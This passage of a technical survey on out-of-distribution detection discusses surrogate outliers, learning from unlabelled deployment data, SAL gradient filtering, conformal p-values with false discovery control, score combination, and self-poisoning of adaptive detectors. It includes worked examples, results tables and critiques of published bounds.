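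The theorem also assumes that the best detector for the real OOD data is among the best for the surrogates. This is true if some detector separates ID data from everything else without error, but not if the distributions overlap, as they do in the example with dolls and landscapes.

Collecting new kinds of outlier is expensive, so Yao and colleagues create them by blending pairs of surrogates pixel by pixel. Their method, diverseMix, tends to give more weight to whichever image the network currently scores as more like ID data. They argue that blending increases diversity and therefore lowers the bound. Their argument requires the blends to be OOD, which their assumptions do not ensure. For example, if ID inputs lie between −1 and 1, the average of outliers at −3 and 3 is an ID input. This is unlikely to happen with photographs, since a blend of two usually resembles neither.

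With CIFAR-100 as ID data and downsized ImageNet images as surrogates, blending them with random weights lowered average FPR95 from 16.3% to 12.6%, and diverseMix lowered it to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues also found that using fewer images from the same 1,000 categories made little difference, while using fewer categories with the same number of images made detection clearly worse.

Their ImageNet experiment shows that the location of the surrogates also matters. It used 200 classes as in-distribution data and the other 800 as surrogates.

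| Method | FPR95, near OOD | FPR95, far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no surrogates | 70.4% | 53.9% |
| Energy training with surrogates | 60.7% | 58.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| diverseMix | 59.8% | 48.6% |

The surrogates are photographs of objects, much like the ID data. Training on them improved the energy score for near OOD data but made it worse for far OOD data. Blending the photographs removed the decline on far OOD data, perhaps because blended photographs look less like ordinary ones.

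### Learning from unlabelled inputs

Inputs collected after deployment avoid the problem of choosing surrogates, because their OOD part comes from q itself. Their density is the mixture m(x) = (1 − π)·p(x) + π·q(x). Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, divide this by p:

m(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π·q(x)/p(x).

If π is above zero, m/p rises whenever q/p rises, so the inputs with the highest m/p have the lowest likelihood ratio p/q. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, an optimal detector rejects these inputs first. A discriminator trained to distinguish the ID sample from the unlabelled sample estimates p/(p + m), so it learns the ideal ranking without OOD labels, and the designer doesn't need to know π or q.

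In the example with dolls, suppose 10% of the submitted images are OOD. The ratio m/p is then 1.80 for smooth close-ups, 0.91 for ordinary snapshots and 0.95 for blurred shapes. The discriminator accepts snapshots most readily and close-ups least, which is the correct order. The method also works when OOD inputs lie where p is highest. A single such input looks normal, but many of them make the unlabelled data more concentrated than the ID data.

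Fang and colleagues' impossibility theorems don't apply here, because they concern algorithms that receive only ID samples. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the available detectors have a finite VC dimension, both error rates approach those of the best available detector with a false alarm rate of α as the two samples grow. This holds for any q. The guarantee covers later inputs only if they come from the same mixture as the unlabelled sample. It doesn't cover screenshots, for example, if the app starts to receive them and the unlabelled sample had none.

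### The cost of a small share of OOD inputs

When π is small, the unlabelled data have almost the same distribution as ID data. If 1% of the submitted images are OOD, m/p is 0.991 for snapshots and 0.995 for blurred shapes, and the discriminator's ideal outputs for the two differ by only 0.001.

A detector accepts a share

(1 − π)·(1 − false alarm rate) + π·(miss rate)

of the unlabelled inputs. At a fixed false alarm rate, lowering the miss rate from 40% to 30% lowers this share by only 10π percentage points. For that change to be twice the standard error of the measured share at a false alarm rate of 5%, a user needs about 4,000 unlabelled inputs at π = 0.1, 210,000 at π = 0.01 and 19 million at π = 0.001.

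Errors in the false alarm rate matter just as much. Blanchard and colleagues prove that

excess miss rate ≤ [excess share accepted + (1 − π)·ε] / π,

where each excess is measured against the best available detector and ε is the amount by which the false alarm rate exceeds α. At π = 0.01, exceeding the allowed rate by a tenth of a percentage point can therefore add 9.9 points to the bound on the miss rate.

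At π = 0 the unlabelled data contain no information about q, so the discriminator can do no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues compared the discriminator with a density threshold on 18 small datasets. The table gives AUROC for four of them.

| Dataset | Density threshold | Unlabelled data, π = 0.5 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.1 | π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
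| Waveform | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Heart | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Thyroid | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Unlabelled data help most where the density threshold fails, as on the ionosphere data. On the thyroid data the threshold already works well, and learning from a few dozen unlabelled examples makes the result worse at every π.

As a compromise, Blanchard and colleagues add some uniformly distributed artificial points to the unlabelled sample. If the sample contains no real OOD inputs, the discriminator learns to separate ID data from uniform data, which amounts to thresholding the density. If it contains many, they outweigh the artificial points. Adding as many artificial points as there were unlabelled examples raised AUROC on the thyroid data from 0.59 to 0.85 at π = 0 and left it almost unchanged at π = 0.5.

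### Why the share itself may be unknowable

Even unlimited data may not be enough to determine π. Suppose 10% of the submitted images are dolls and the rest are faces. The data would have the same distribution if 80% were faces and 20% were OOD images, with half of the OOD images being dolls and the other half indistinguishable from faces.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore define the share as the smallest π that could have produced the mixture, which is 1 minus the lowest value of m/p. If p is N(0,1), q is N(0,2²) and 10% of inputs are OOD, then q/p is lowest at zero, where it is 0.5. The lowest value of m/p is then 0.95, so the smallest possible share is 5%, half the true share.

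This doesn't affect detection, because every description of the mixture leads to the same ranking. But π determines how many of the detector's warnings are correct, so a lower bound on π is useful. If a detector with a false alarm rate of 5% flags 10% of the unlabelled inputs, it accepts 90% of them, compared with 95% of ID inputs. At least 1 − 0.90/0.95 = 5.3% of the unlabelled inputs are therefore OOD, and at most 47% of the warnings are false. With finite samples, both figures need a margin for error.

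Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for continuous data, no method can give a useful upper bound on π that is valid for all distributions, because OOD inputs may be arbitrarily hard to tell from ID ones. A user can therefore become confident that some inputs are OOD, but can never establish from the data alone that few or none are.

### Filtering unlabelled data with gradients

A discriminator learns more easily if the unlabelled sample contains a larger share of OOD inputs. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, propose SAL (Separate And Learn), which filters the sample first. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, later included the work as a chapter. SAL has five steps:

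1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled ID data, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights for each ID input, and average these gradients.
2. For each unlabelled input, treat the predicted label as correct, compute the gradient and subtract the ID average.
3. Find the top singular vector of the resulting vectors, the direction along which their squared lengths add up to the most.
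4. Score each unlabelled input by its squared length along that direction, and flag it if the score exceeds a cut-off T. About 95% of ID inputs should score below T.
5. Train a discriminator to tell the labelled ID data from the flagged inputs, together with the classifier.

Suppose the vectors in step 2 have two entries. For 90 ID inputs, both entries lie within 0.1 of zero, and for ten OOD inputs the vector is (2, 1). The top singular vector points almost exactly along (2, 1), so OOD inputs score about 5 and ID inputs at most 0.02. But if five OOD inputs have the vector (2, 0) and the other five have (0, 1.5), the top singular vector points along the first axis, so the second group scores close to zero and the filter misses half of the OOD inputs. Du and colleagues also tried several singular vectors and report similar results.

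Their first theorem bounds the errors of the filter. With unlimited data, it wrongly flags at most 8βR/T of the ID inputs, where R is the lowest loss that any available classifier achieves on ID data and β limits how quickly gradients change with the weights. The main part of the bound on misses is zero if the average gradients of the ID data and the unlabelled data differ by at least

2.011·√(8βR) + 1.011·√π

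for every classifier with a low enough ID loss.

Du and colleagues report that this condition holds easily in practice, but it becomes stricter as π falls. Only a share π of the unlabelled data is OOD, so the two averages differ by π times the distance between the average ID and OOD gradients. Even if R is zero, that distance must be at least about 1/√π, which is 3.2 at π = 0.1 and 10 at π = 0.01.

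The proof of the bound on misses also appears to contain an error. It shows that OOD inputs have an average score of at least some value τ, then divides all scores by the largest possible score M without dividing τ. The main part of the published bound is zero whenever τ is 1 or more. But if every OOD input scores 2, M is 100 and T is 50, the filter misses all of them. Dividing τ by M as well changes this part of the bound to

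(1 − τ/M) / (1 − T/M).

With τ = 2, M = 100 and T = 1, it is 99%, so the guarantee is very weak unless OOD scores are close to the maximum.

With finite data, the bounds include extra terms that grow with √(d/n), where d here is the number of weights and n the number of labelled examples. The experiments use 25,000 labelled images and a network with about two million weights, so √(d/n) is about 9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of that size doesn't restrict it. A second theorem bounds the loss of the final discriminator. One of its terms is proportional to R·(1 − π)/π, so a small π again weakens the guarantee.

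### SAL in practice

Du and colleagues used half of CIFAR-100's training images as labelled data and mixed the other half with OOD images, which made up 10% of the mixture. The table gives FPR95, with the average taken over five OOD collections. KNN+ is a nearest-neighbour detector whose features come from contrastive training, and WOODS is an earlier method for unlabelled data.

| Method | Training data | SVHN | Places365 | Textures | Average |
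|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ID only | 84.6% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 79.9% |
| KNN+ | ID only | 32.2% | 68.3% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| Outlier exposure | ID and mixture | 1.6% | 60.2% | 27.9% | 18.9% |
| WOODS | ID and mixture | 0.1% | 29.6% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| SAL | ID and mixture | 0.1% | 3.5% | 5.7% | 1.9% |

These were very low error rates for CIFAR-100 in 2024, but the OOD images in each mixture came from the same collection as the test images. For example, the detector tested on house numbers had been trained on thousands of unlabelled images, a tenth of which were house numbers. The comparison with MSP and KNN+ therefore measures the value of having examples from q more than the quality of the method. Outlier exposure was also at a disadvantage, because it treated the whole mixture as outliers, including the 90% that were ID images, and so learned to be uncertain on ID images. The fairest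 comparison is with WOODS, which was designed for such mixtures.

The filter contributes to this result but makes many errors. With textures in the mixture, it wrongly flagged 3.7% of the ID images and missed 30% of the textures. OOD images made up 10% of the mixture and about 68% of the flagged images. The retrained discriminator missed only 5.7% of new textures, so it must have learned from the flagged textures to recognise many of the kind that the filter missed. When Du and colleagues replaced the filter's score with the overall size of a different gradient, average FPR95 rose from 1.9% to 23.8%.

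About a third of the flagged images were ID. If these were a random sample of ID data, they would not affect the ideal ranking, by Blanchard and colleagues' argument. But the filter selects ID images with unusual gradients, so the discriminator may learn to reject more images like them. If the filter had the same error rates at π = 0.01, about 84% of the flagged images would be ID.

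## Thresholds with a guaranteed false alarm rate

The usual threshold is the value that 95% of held-out ID scores exceed, so setting it requires no OOD data. With a small correction for the number of held-out inputs, this threshold gives an average false alarm rate of at most 5% for any ID distribution and any score.

### The conformal p-value

The guarantee requires exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, which is true of independent draws from one distribution. For the age-guessing app, held-out faces and newly submitted faces are exchangeable if they come from the same source, but not if the held-out faces are studio portraits and users submit snapshots. Exchangeability also fails if the network trained on the held-out faces, which would probably raise those faces' scores.

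Suppose the designer sets aside n ID inputs as a calibration set and scores them. The conformal p-value of a new input is

(1 + number of calibration scores no higher than its own) / (n + 1),

and the detector rejects the input if this value is at most α.

If the new input is ID and no scores tie, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the lowest) to n + 1. The p-value is this rank divided by n + 1. It is at most α only when the rank is at most α(n + 1), which happens with probability at most α. Ties raise p-values, so they only make false alarms rarer.

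With 99 calibration scores and α = 5%, the detector rejects an input when at most 4 of them are at or below the input's score. It therefore rejects a new ID input only if that input's score is among the five lowest of the 100, which happens with probability exactly 5%. With fewer than 19 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is above 5%, so the detector never rejects anything.

The proof does not use q, so the guarantee does not limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses. If the score is a random number unrelated to the input, the detector still has a 5% false alarm rate but misses 95% of OOD inputs. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that the guarantee "controls false exclusion only". In its simulations with a 5% target, the observed false alarm rates were between 4.9% and 5.2%.

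The 5% is also an average over all ID inputs. If a tenth of the app's users are over 80, the detector could reject half of their photographs and no others.

### The luck of one calibration set

The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, but a designer usually has only one. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021), the actual false alarm rate for a continuous score varies across calibration sets, following a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 calibration scores and α = 5%, the rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in ten gives a rate above 8%. With 1,999 scores, the standard deviation is 0.5 points.

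Bates and colleagues therefore construct larger p-values. For all but a share δ of calibration sets, these p-values are valid at every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration scores and δ = 10%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The detector then rejects fewer inputs, including fewer OOD inputs.

### Testing many inputs at once

Someone who has to check every warning may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are ID. Controlling it means testing many inputs together, and their p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be high, every new input gets a lower p-value.

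The correlation between the p-values of two ID inputs is only 1/(n + 2), but its effect can accumulate over a batch. Fisher's method tests whether a batch contains any OOD inputs by summing −2 log(p-value) over the batch. With n = 1,000 calibration scores and a batch of 3,000 ID inputs, the correlation roughly doubles the standard deviation of this sum. Bates and colleagues show that a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% then has an actual rate of about 20.5%.

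The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/m, and flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values are positively dependent in a way that keeps the false discovery rate, averaged over calibration sets, at or below α.

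This control can cause a detector to miss many OOD inputs when they are rare. In the first section's example with 100 OOD inputs among 10,000, the detector flagged 91 of them but raised 495 false alarms. Suppose its scores follow the normal distributions three units apart. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure flags about 40 inputs, of which about 36 are OOD, so it misses about 64 of the 100 OOD inputs. It also needs p-values as small as 0.0004, which require at least 2,499 calibration scores.

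Bates and colleagues tested the procedure on seven datasets, with 10% OOD inputs in each test set and a target false discovery rate of 20%. They added a correction for the share of ID inputs. They scored inputs with an isolation forest, which measures how few random splits separate an input from the rest. The table compares ordinary conformal p-values with the larger, adjusted ones on five of the datasets. One calibration set in ten gives a false discovery rate above the 90th percentile.

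| Dataset | False discovery rate, ordinary (average) | Ordinary (90th percentile) | Adjusted (90th percentile) | OOD inputs detected, ordinary | OOD inputs detected, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 20% | 23% | 20% | 98% | 98% |
| Credit card | 19% | 23% | 20% | 68% | 61% |
| Digits | 20% | 27% | 17% | 42% | 10% |
| Mammography | 19% | 29% | 17% | 18% | 6% |
| ALOI | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

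The average false discovery rate is close to or below the target on every dataset, while the share of OOD inputs detected ranges from 0% to 98%.

Later work extends these methods. Ma, Zou and Liu (2025), in *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, control the false discovery rate for inputs that arrive one at a time. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share of false discoveries instead of its average.

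### Combining several scores

Since no score works best against every q, a designer may want to use several. Adding them can hide a difference between ID and OOD inputs. Suppose two scores independently follow N(0,1) for ID inputs, and OOD inputs score three units lower on one and three units higher on the other. The sum has the same distribution for both, so a test on the sum at a 5% false alarm rate detects only 5% of OOD inputs. Flagging an input when either score falls below its own 2.5% threshold detects 85%. If both scores are three units lower for OOD inputs instead, the sum does slightly better, detecting 99.5% against 98%.

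Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute a conformal p-value for each of k scores of the same input. They flag the input if, for some i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most

αi / (C·k), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k).

The sum in C allows for any dependence between the scores, and ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. For a large enough calibration set, the false alarm rate is provably at most α with probability 1 − δ.

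With 11 scores, α = 10% and ε = 1, a single p-value must be at most 0.15% to trigger a warning on its own. By Magesh and colleagues' formula, the guarantee then needs about 10,600 calibration inputs to hold with 90% confidence. Their experiments used 5,000, which would be enough with ε = 2 and stricter cut-offs. The networks had also already been trained on the set these images came from, so the images may not be exchangeable with new ones. The measured false alarm rates still stayed within the bound.

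The table shows the share of OOD images detected at a 10% false alarm rate by a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The nine scores are the energy score and two scores for each of four layers, a Mahalanobis score and a score based on correlations between features.

| OOD images | Energy | Mahalanobis, one layer | Mahalanobis, four layers combined | All nine combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 42.4% | 93.0% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
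| ImageNet | 94.9% | 82.8% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| LSUN | 96.9% | 84.1% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| iSUN | 95.1% | 83.2% | 95.3% | 96.3% |

The combination avoids the energy score's failure on SVHN. Using more layers accounts for most of the improvement over the single Mahalanobis score, and the other scores add one or two points. Magesh and colleagues say that no one can guarantee a detection rate without prior information about the possible OOD distributions, so these results apply only to the collections they tested.

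### Updating a detector from deployment data

ID inputs can change after deployment, which breaks exchangeability. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured the effect on false alarm rates in 96 combinations of networks and datasets covering images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data for a 10% false alarm rate gave a rate of 19.4% on new ID data.

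One remedy is to recalibrate on recent inputs, but some of them may be OOD. Suppose 10 of the 99 calibration inputs are OOD and have the ten lowest scores. At α = 5%, the detector then rejects a new input only if it scores below the fifth-lowest calibration score. It raises almost no false alarms but misses 6 in 11 new OOD inputs from the same source as those ten. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) finds that contamination usually has this effect.

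Adaptive detectors use their own decisions to update a stored bank of examples. Some add accepted inputs to a bank of ID examples, so any OOD inputs accepted by mistake make similar OOD inputs look more like ID data. Others add the most unusual inputs from each batch to a bank of OOD examples. If a batch contains only ID inputs, all the additions are mistakes, and they make nearby ID inputs look more like OOD data.

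Balachandran models the share ρ of a bank's contents that were added by mistake. If the chance that the next addition is a mistake is a + bρ, capped at 1, then ρ rises whenever this chance exceeds ρ and falls whenever it is lower. With a above zero, ρ settles at

a / (1 − b)

if b is below 1 and this value is at most 1. Otherwise the bank eventually consists almost entirely of mistakes. With a = 0.1, for example, ρ settles at 0.2 when b = 0.5 and at 0.5 when b = 0.8, but it reaches 1 when b = 0.9. Balachandran compares b to the reproduction number of an epidemic, because any b of 1 or more leads to complete poisoning however small a is.

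The table gives the values that Balachandran measured for OOD banks, with the resulting ρ.

| OOD share π | a | b | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

Poisoning is worst when OOD inputs are rare, but feedback contributes little to it at π = 1%, where b is close to zero. The detector adds a fixed share of every batch, so it makes mistakes whenever a batch contains too few OOD inputs. None of the measured slopes reached 1.

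The paper also predicts the value of π at which ρ passes one half, and reports agreement in all 96 settings. The test is weak because it used only four values of π and allowed an error of half an order of magnitude, and because ρ passed one half near π = 1%, the lowest value tested.

When OOD inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the data, updating the OOD bank lowered AUROC by 0.163 on average, and by 0.114 in a repeat with new random seeds. OOD inputs that were accepted and stored in an ID bank did much less harm, lowering AUROC by 0.026.

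Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, decides which inputs to add to the bank by comparing them with a fixed set of ID examples, so earlier mistakes can't cause new ones. Mistakes never exceeded 11.1% of the bank in the main experiments. However, WARDEN detected a median of 11 percentage points fewer OOD inputs than the original score did with the full false alarm allowance.

Another test shows that a false alarm guarantee implies little about misses. As Balachandran moved the features of OOD inputs towards those of ID examples, WARDEN's detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%, while its average false alarm rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%.

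### A ceiling on detection without labels

Balachandran also proves a limit on any method that sets its threshold from old ID scores and unlabelled new ones. The proof compares two situations that produce the same data. Let T be the score below which 5% of the old ID inputs fall, and let π be 20%.

In one situation, the ID data haven't changed, and the OOD scores are distributed exactly like the ID scores below T. The new inputs that score below T are then 5% of the ID inputs and all the OOD inputs, or 4% + 20% = 24% of all new inputs. In the other situation, there are no OOD inputs, and the ID data have changed so that 24% of them score below T.

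A method that keeps false alarms at 5% in the second situation can flag only 5% of the inputs. Because the data are the same, it uses the same threshold in the first situation. There, OOD and ID scores below T have the same distribution, so it detects only 5/24 = 21% of the OOD inputs. Someone who knew that the ID data hadn't changed could cut at T and detect all of them. In general, the ceiling is

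α / (π + α(1 − π)).

The ceiling applies to this worst case, and only if the method must also control false alarms under the matching change in ID data. Blanchard and colleagues avoid the ceiling in their guarantee for learning from unlabelled data by assuming that the ID sample still represents current ID inputs.

CDC, Balachandran's recalibration method, estimates an upper limit on π and flags at most a fraction α(1 − limit) of recent inputs. If the limit is correct, this controls false alarms, because they make up (1 − π) × (false alarm rate) of all inputs. But unlabelled data alone can't establish the limit. The designer must either choose one or assume that the change in ID data affects the estimate more than OOD inputs with ordinary scores do.

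CDC kept the false alarm rate below the 10% target in all 1,695 tests where the ID data changed substantially and π was at most 10%. The last column below gives its median detection rate as a share of the rate achieved by a threshold set using labelled ID data.

| OOD share π | Ceiling, α = 5% | Ceiling, α = 10% | CDC, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 92% | 81% |
| 5% | 51% | 69% | 75% |
| 10% | 34% | 53% | 54% |
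| 20% | 21% | 36% | not tested |

The results are close to the ceiling, and two exceed it, which is possible because the OOD data in these tests were not the worst case. So, as Balachandran acknowledges, the results don't show that CDC is nearly optimal. CDC flags at most a share α of all inputs, so it can detect at most a share α/π of OOD inputs, even if they are easy to recognise. At α = 10% and π = 50%, it can detect at most 20% of them.

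A few labels would distinguish the two situations in the proof. At α = 5% and π = 20%, five in six of the inputs below T are OOD in the first situation, and none are in the second. In the first situation, the chance that five of these inputs picked at random would include no OOD inputs is about 1 in 8,000.
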